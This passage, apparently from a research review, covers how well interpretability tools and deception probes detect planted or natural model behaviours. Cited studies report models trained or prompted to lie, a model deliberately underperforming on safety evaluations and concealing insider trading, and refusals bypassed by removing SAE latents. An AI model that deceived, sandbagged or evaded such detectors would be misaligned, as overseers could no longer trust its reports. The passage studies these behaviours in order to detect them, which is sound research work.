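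Smaller details of the training had less consistent effects. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake models, which the tools mostly failed to read anyway. Replacing the adapted submarine examples with entirely synthetic ones generally made the submarine behaviour harder to read with the logit lens and steering, even when the models showed it at similar rates.

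### Mixing in other data, with the rate held constant

Once the behaviour rates matched, mixing in unrelated data no longer reliably changed the oracles' success. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found large reductions with much less unrelated data.

Matching the rates probably accounts for some of the disagreement. A mixed model often needs more training to show the behaviour at the same rate. For the cake facts, for example, Szablewski and colleagues used 13,504 examples for mixed DPO, about half of them on cakes, but only 2,688 for DPO alone. Some of the reduction in the earlier study may therefore have come from weaker behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because the traces there also faded in Qwen and Gemma models that kept much more of the false belief.

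Mixing general chat data into the training can also introduce a new difference between the test model and the original. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases in a medical question-answering model and found that mixing changed how it wrote out its reasoning. In all six comparisons, a language model could distinguish the mixed version from the original more easily than the unmixed version. After mixing with one chat data set, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Mixing was unnecessary in this case, because the activations had shown almost no trace of the training beforehand.

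### When training damages the model

Narrow training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *How to Train Your Model Organism* gives an example of two models that state false facts about cake equally often, but one of them gets stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* raised a similar concern a few months earlier and argued for much more natural test models.

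Wang and colleagues propose several checks, each comparing the model organism with the model it came from:

- Behaviour: how often does the model show the behaviour when the trigger is present, and how often when only the trigger has been changed?
- General ability: how does it score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality? A specialist model also takes a test in its own field.
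- Natural reasoning: can a language model tell its worked answers to maths problems from the original model's?
- Natural activations: how many of the Patchscope tokens for δ reveal the purpose of the training?

All but the behaviour check give a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no worse than, or indistinguishable from, the original model. Ability scores are ratios to the original's, with a maximum of 1. If the language model correctly identifies the source of the reasoning with probability d, the score for natural reasoning is:

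natural reasoning = 2(1 − d), with a maximum of 1

Guessing gives d = 0.5 and a score of 1. If the language model is right 77% of the time, the score is 0.46.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of Pando's car models that had learned only to answer "yes" or "no". The released models averaged 86% of the original model's chat quality and scored 0.47 on natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train new versions on the same decision rules, which recovered much of the loss. The released models' failure to give reasons after "because" may therefore be partly due to damage from training on one-word answers. If so, tests on these models would understate how useful it is to ask a model for its reasons.

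The repairs also affected one of the interpretability tools, the logit lens. Investigators using it tended to improve more at recovering the rule where retraining restored more general ability. Changes in the four scores accounted for 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. One model's decisions depended heavily on the car's brand. In the cases where a BMW got a "no", brand names appeared among the lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. Four of five investigators missed the brand before retraining, and only one missed it afterwards.

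Rule complexity confounds this analysis. Among the released models, nearly every investigator did better on those with greater general ability, even one that had no tool and saw only ten examples of the model's answers. The model's general ability can't have helped that investigator. Wang and colleagues found that simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to general ability when a model learns them. The correlations disappeared when they controlled for rule complexity.

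The logit-lens result more likely reflects a real effect on the logit lens than differences in the complexity of the models' rules. Complexity could still link the changes under retraining, because models with simple rules have less damage to repair and less room for improvement. But if it explained the logit-lens result, the investigator without a tool should have shown the same pattern, and it didn't. Most of the other tools showed no reliable link.

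### The correlation of 0.76

Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from the matched set. They subtracted the average for each planted behaviour so that an easy behaviour couldn't create a correlation by itself. The rank correlation between a model's MMLU score and how well the logit lens revealed its behaviour was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.92. The correlation was 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning.

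These figures apply only when the lens reads the model's own activations.

| Tool | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Logit lens on the model's own activations | +0.76 |
| Logit lens on differences from a reference model | +0.16 |
| Activation oracle on the model's own activations | −0.31 |
| Activation oracle on differences | −0.08 |

Most of the 0.76 association between MMLU and the logit-lens score reflects the training method. A randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of scoring higher on MMLU than a model trained on conversations or documents, and a 96% chance of having a higher logit-lens score. DPO could raise both scores without either affecting the other.

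The logit-lens scores behind the correlation are also tiny. For the submarine models, they range from 0.00016 to 0.00087, no higher than the noise floor that Szablewski and colleagues estimated at the same layer. The token that most clearly separates the DPO models from the others is "/sub", which could refer to submarines but also looks like a piece of code. DPO keeps a model close to its original, so ordinary OLMo might produce the same token. Running the lens on ordinary OLMo would show whether the token comes from the training.

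### Biases in both directions

Narrow training and damage can bias a test result in opposite directions. About a quarter of the Patchscope tokens for the two cake models trained on documents concerned baking or the false facts, compared with almost none for the other five. A tool that compares a model with its original would look better on the document-trained models than it really is. This may partly explain why white-box tools in AuditBench helped mainly on models that had learned from documents. On the damaged Pando models, the logit lens looked worse than it really is.

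In the medical models, the same check gave opposite results depending on the bias. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. They then measured how many of the Jacobian lens's words were relevant to the bias. Across 163 models, better chat quality correlated with more relevant words for the race bias (+0.29), but with fewer for the gender bias (−0.40) and the age bias (−0.49).

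The effect of training on a score depends on the behaviour and on how the tool measures it, so a tester can't correct for the training by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Nobody has yet shown how to predict the effect for a new behaviour.

### Merging the trained model with the original

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

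W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

The merged model ranges from the original at q = 0 to the trained model at q = 1. Merging is useful if lowering q reduces the side effects more than it reduces the behaviour. With LoRA fine-tuning, which learns a small correction to the original weights, merging only requires multiplying that correction by q, so a tester can try several values without training again.

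One of the age-bias models chose the aggressive treatment on 72% of relevant questions. The rate stayed near that level as q was lowered to 0.8, and fell below the researchers' minimum of 60% only when q was 0.6 or lower. Lowering q across its full range raised the model's medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original's, though some of that gain presumably came at values too low to keep the bias.

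Among models that still had the planted bias, merging raised the mean of the validation scores by only 0.003 to 0.012 over DPO alone. Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to DPO had raised it by 0.03 to 0.04, so the choice of training method matters more than merging. The researchers acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee a realistic model, because people can optimise for these particular checks.

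### What to report, and what holds up

Because readability varies so much between training methods, more runs on one model organism can't make up for having only one. If k models each get n independent runs, the standard error of the average success rate is:

standard error = √(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Suppose the true success rates vary across models with a standard deviation τ of 0.3, and single runs on one model vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. A thousand runs on one model then estimate the mean success rate across models with a standard error of 0.30, while a hundred runs on each of ten models reduce it to 0.10. This assumes that the ten models are a fair sample of training methods, which ten models trained by the same method would not be.

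For each test model, a useful report would include:

- the behaviour rate on relevant and unrelated prompts, and the original model's rate on both;
- how often an investigator identifies the behaviour from ordinary answers alone;
- general ability and natural reasoning compared with the original model;
- the tool's score for each training method, with the layer and any reference model it used;
- the score that the same procedure gives for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

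Some conclusions have held across these variations. Subtracting a reference model helps a great deal. Without one, the logit-lens score stayed below 0.001 for every OLMo model in the main comparison, at all three layers that Szablewski and colleagues tested. This matters for audits because many deployed models have no natural reference that isolates the behaviour. Activation oracles and steering also had low success on integrated DPO across three behaviours and two base models, although both base models have only about a billion parameters and all three behaviours are harmless.

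Rankings have not stayed consistent across test models. A result such as "tool A beats tool B" or "documents hide a behaviour better than conversations" needs evidence from several behaviours, training methods and base models before anyone applies it to a new model.

How much a result on a model organism proves also depends on the organism's purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard as the real problem, from constructed ones, which should resemble it. Students of DPO teachers could serve as worst cases for activation oracles. If an oracle can read them reliably, that is good evidence it can handle easier cases, even if nobody would train a real model that way. An oracle that fails on them might still detect a flaw that arose in ordinary training, but only a test on models that resemble the real case could show whether it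 does.

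## Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

A model organism gives the tester a known answer, but only about behaviour that somebody put there. To test a measure on a model's ordinary behaviour, researchers first have to find out by experiment what causes it. They edit the prompt, collect many new responses and compare how often the behaviour occurs:

effect of an edit = rate with the edited prompt − rate with the original prompt

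They need many responses because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### A mistake caused by two names

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues automate this procedure with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

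Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 then renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change the arithmetic, and Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent also tried other edits.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters: a, b | 3% |
| Rename only max: a, min | 17% |
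| Rename only min: max, offset | 7% |
| Rename both: upper, lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma apparently treats anything called max and min as the limits of the output. The mistake occurs reliably only when both names are present, and the rest of the script doesn't affect it. The experiments identify a cause in the prompt, but they don't show how the network gets from the names to the wrong answer.

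CHIVE found such cases by running models on 4,714 prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. For each unexpected behaviour, Opus wrote one yes/no question that could be answered from a single response, and a separate model answered it for every response from before and after each edit. The measured effects are therefore valid even when Opus's explanation is wrong, as long as the separate model answers correctly.

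### Turning experiments into a prediction test

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on an edited prompt. For each behaviour, they wrote up to four claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discarded edits with effects in between.

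The wide gap makes the labels less sensitive to chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points. An edit with a real effect of 30 points could easily have a measured effect of 20 or 40, but the measurement would seldom reach 50 or drop below 15.

The false claims are plausible, because each describes an edit that the investigating agent thought worth trying. Language-model judges removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect didn't recur in a second run. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained.

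A predictor model reads the transcript and the claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In the other conditions it can also query one of three tools up to five times:

- With an activation oracle, it chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about the activations there.
- With a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), it chooses up to 32 tokens per query and gets a written description of the activation at each.
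- With an SAE, it also chooses up to 32 tokens, and gets the labels of the 15 most active latents at each.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for three predictors on Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

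No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either.

### Attempts to overturn the result

Since all three tools had helped investigators on planted behaviours, the researchers tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help here, but nothing they tried produced a gain. Allowing two or ten queries instead of five, or 16 or 64 tokens per query, changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004 compared with the transcript alone, and every 95% interval included zero. On short transcripts, they gave Opus the NLA's descriptions of every token at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They also trained new activation oracles for Qwen on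 additional data.

Restoring the claims the judges had removed made no difference, and neither did switching Qwen to a mode in which it writes out its reasoning. In one case in that mode, Qwen was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

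### Both ends of the link but not the link

The tools did change the predictor's answers. In one useful case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so Opus correctly concluded that the edit wouldn't help and lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

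In another case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch and used the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and because xQc is one, Opus treated the default setting as irrelevant. Its probability fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and it got a claim wrong that it had got right from the transcript.

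Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools' output usually covers both the feature that the edit changes and the behaviour, but rarely states that one causes the other. They checked this on 479 true claims by having a language model read the NLA descriptions that the predictor had requested. They found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three claims (0.6%), or 1.2% when they included the descriptions of every token in the transcript.

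Weaker clues were more common. The NLA gave at least one description supporting the link for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what Opus could already read in the transcript. Without a clear link, Opus tended to decide that an edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

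This also suggests why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A secret word stands out in the activations because it isn't in the prompt, whereas the names max and min are in the prompt, along with dozens of other things that might have caused the mistake.

### How much the null result proves

The researchers let the predictor read the model's activations but not change them, because a predictor that edits activations comes close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. This rule is reasonable, but it excludes ablation and interchange interventions.

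*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how intervention can trace an influence that a model's responses often don't mention. The researchers asked two models to judge real moral disputes, with or without a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found an open mention of it in only 113 of 500 responses. To trace its effect, they kept the text of each response fixed and trained a small network to edit the middle-layer activations so that the model's next-word probabilities matched those it would have had under the other prompt. Much of the effect passed through the words of the question and, surprisingly, through filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They confirmed this by patching the original model's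 own activations at those tokens.

Someone reading descriptions of line breaks would probably not have found this result. But Im and colleagues knew from the start that the suggestion was the cause, and asked only where its effect travelled. They didn't test whether intervening would help someone decide which of several possible edits matters.

Another objection is that the transcript may already contain most of what anyone could predict. Nobody knows the highest possible score, and some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Some evidence suggests there is room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and on new claims with vague causes it scored 0.848, compared with 0.822 for Opus. On the filtered claims, though, the two were level, so the room for improvement in the main test is less certain. Qwen's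 advantage doesn't seem to come from access to the activations, since a Llama model trained on the same claims predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well.

Many researchers also use NLAs to get ideas about a behaviour, which they then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases of this kind. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some prompts in its training data had been translated into English but their responses had not. The team gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for likely causes. In every case, both models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the argument that NLAs supply ideas nobody would otherwise have, but there were only four cases, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions.

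Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose instead to judge interpretability work by whether it leads people to make useful decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, such as removing bad training data or repairing a fault. A tool could meet this standard without improving predictions about edited prompts. However, Orgad and colleagues also want it to outperform simpler methods, namely prompting and fine-tuning.

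### Why a false statement is not yet a lie

Anyone can check whether Gemma has misstated a range, but researchers disagree about which responses count as deception, and so about which labels to use to train and test a probe.

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. They trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes, then tested them where the model deceived without being told to. Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading in one test and deliberately did badly on safety evaluations in another. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression did best of the kinds of probe the Apollo team tried.

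The probes reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a whole response by its average score. The two methods can give very different thresholds, for example if short honest responses score high but contribute few tokens. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing data set from 96% to 73.2%.

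A more basic difficulty is knowing which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a response fits this definition depends on what the model believes and intends, and a false statement can have several other explanations.

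Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model may have learned only a reflexive response to the name. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum, which plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened.

The model may also be playing a role. In one honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also wrote "I snap to attention", as a novelist might. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test is similarly ambiguous, because its prompt gives the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha.

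A prompt can change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini maintained this under questioning and was very hard to persuade otherwise. If it had accepted the new identity, "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake, and a low deception score from a probe would be correct.

### Looking for verified lies

The problem is simpler if we ignore intent and look only for lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using both models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

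However, some of its labels are doubtful. In one part of the benchmark, models answer multiple-choice questions under pressure to avoid helping someone cause harm. A model that answers correctly under harmless wording but wrongly under pressure counts as lying. If the answer key is wrong, a true answer can count as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the key, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the responses labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this test on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, so these answers may not have been attempts to deceive.

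Cooney and colleagues built test models with better evidence of belief. They trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. In one kind, the hidden belief is that the user is a woman. The model uses feminine endings when translating a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On new tasks that depended on the user's gender without asking about it, the better of two versions acted on the belief 78% of the time.

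They compared detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under ROC curve, prompted lies | Area under ROC curve, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
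| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four (an area of 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two. A tester with labelled examples of the new kind of lie could reset the threshold, but an auditor wouldn't have those examples.

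Training the models to lie doesn't fully explain the poor results either. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the same secret about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe again did poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.68. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning reduced its accuracy.

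A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the liar's belief. Smith and colleagues identify this circularity as a general problem, because proving that a model is lying requires a lie detector that already works. The test therefore includes only lies that somebody can already detect.

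### Probes on new kinds of lie

Even when researchers accept the labels, a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie probes with full access to the model averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data of the same kind made them slightly worse on the new kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception data sets, and the best probe for each, chosen with hindsight, averaged only 0.797.

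Some probes give reversed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes a form of lying in which the usual expectations are reversed. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists features that deception probes have detected instead of deception, including negation, improbable text, writing style and scenarios that merely involve deception. If a probe relies on one of these features, its classifications will reverse wherever the feature's usual correlation with deception reverses.

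False statements made without intent to deceive provide a direct test of deception probes. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tried such probes on models that were being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or translating somebody else's lie. The probes often wrongly flagged these models as deceptive.

Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) worked perfectly on the other two. But every lie followed an invitation to "play a fiction game", while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the invitation. Changing the subject could not rule this out, because the invitation stayed the same.

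### The case for continuing with probes

One reply is that these probes learned from too narrow a range of lies. A probe trained on all the data sets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* together did well on every one, so some directions do separate truth from falsehood across many settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes that draw on many layers and tokens at once, along with a very varied collection of falsehoods. It reports that these probes detect sabotage in long agent transcripts and deception that the model doesn't put into words.

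Training a probe on more varied examples of deception may not be enough on its own. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on a wider range of deception, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others. Even a probe trained on every known kind of lie will encounter kinds that nobody has collected, so the most informative test holds out a whole kind of lie from training, along with its typical wording.

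Another reply is that a probe can be useful without detecting lying itself. An auditor deciding which of 10,000 conversations to read first can use any signal that correlates with misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues consider this modest goal plausible, and they found across 31 models that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. They think the stronger goal, confidently ruling out that a model holds some belief, is well out of reach. Separating the two goals this way seems right, because a false alarm wastes an auditor's time, whereas a false assurance could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

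### A refusal feature on a new kind of text

A latent or direction can fail on new inputs in the same way as a probe. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could expose faults that ordinary tests miss, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Only sentences about female doctors or male nurses could show which one it represents.

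Their example from a real language model is a feature for refusing harmful requests. They say that researchers found it on chat data and that it failed on web text. The study they cite, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024), reports the opposite failure. Its researchers trained two SAEs on the same small Qwen chat model with identical settings, one on web text and one on chats. They already knew a direction that controls refusal, from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The SAE trained on web text largely missed this direction, and needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct it better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE did.

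This was hard to predict from general quality scores. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat-trained one 81%. The difference in refusals was much clearer. On 100 harmful requests, removing the best latent of the chat-trained SAE bypassed the model's refusals slightly more effectively than removing the known refusal direction, while removing the best latent of the web-text SAE was less effective. The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a latent for them. They trained only one SAE on each kind of text, so some of the gap could be due to the random seed.

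*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found a similar inconsistency in features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Only some of them transferred to new subjects, and ordinary probes outperformed the features on the subjects the probes were trained on.

Both accounts of the refusal feature support Lee and colleagues' demand that researchers say in advance where a claim should hold. The claim "this latent represents refusal" is too vague to be proved wrong. A researcher could instead predict that removing the latent will lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 50 percentage points, whether the requests arrive as chat messages, emails or code comments, and will hardly change the answers to harmless requests. If the prediction failed on code comments, the researcher would have to give up the claim or restrict it to the kinds of text where it held.
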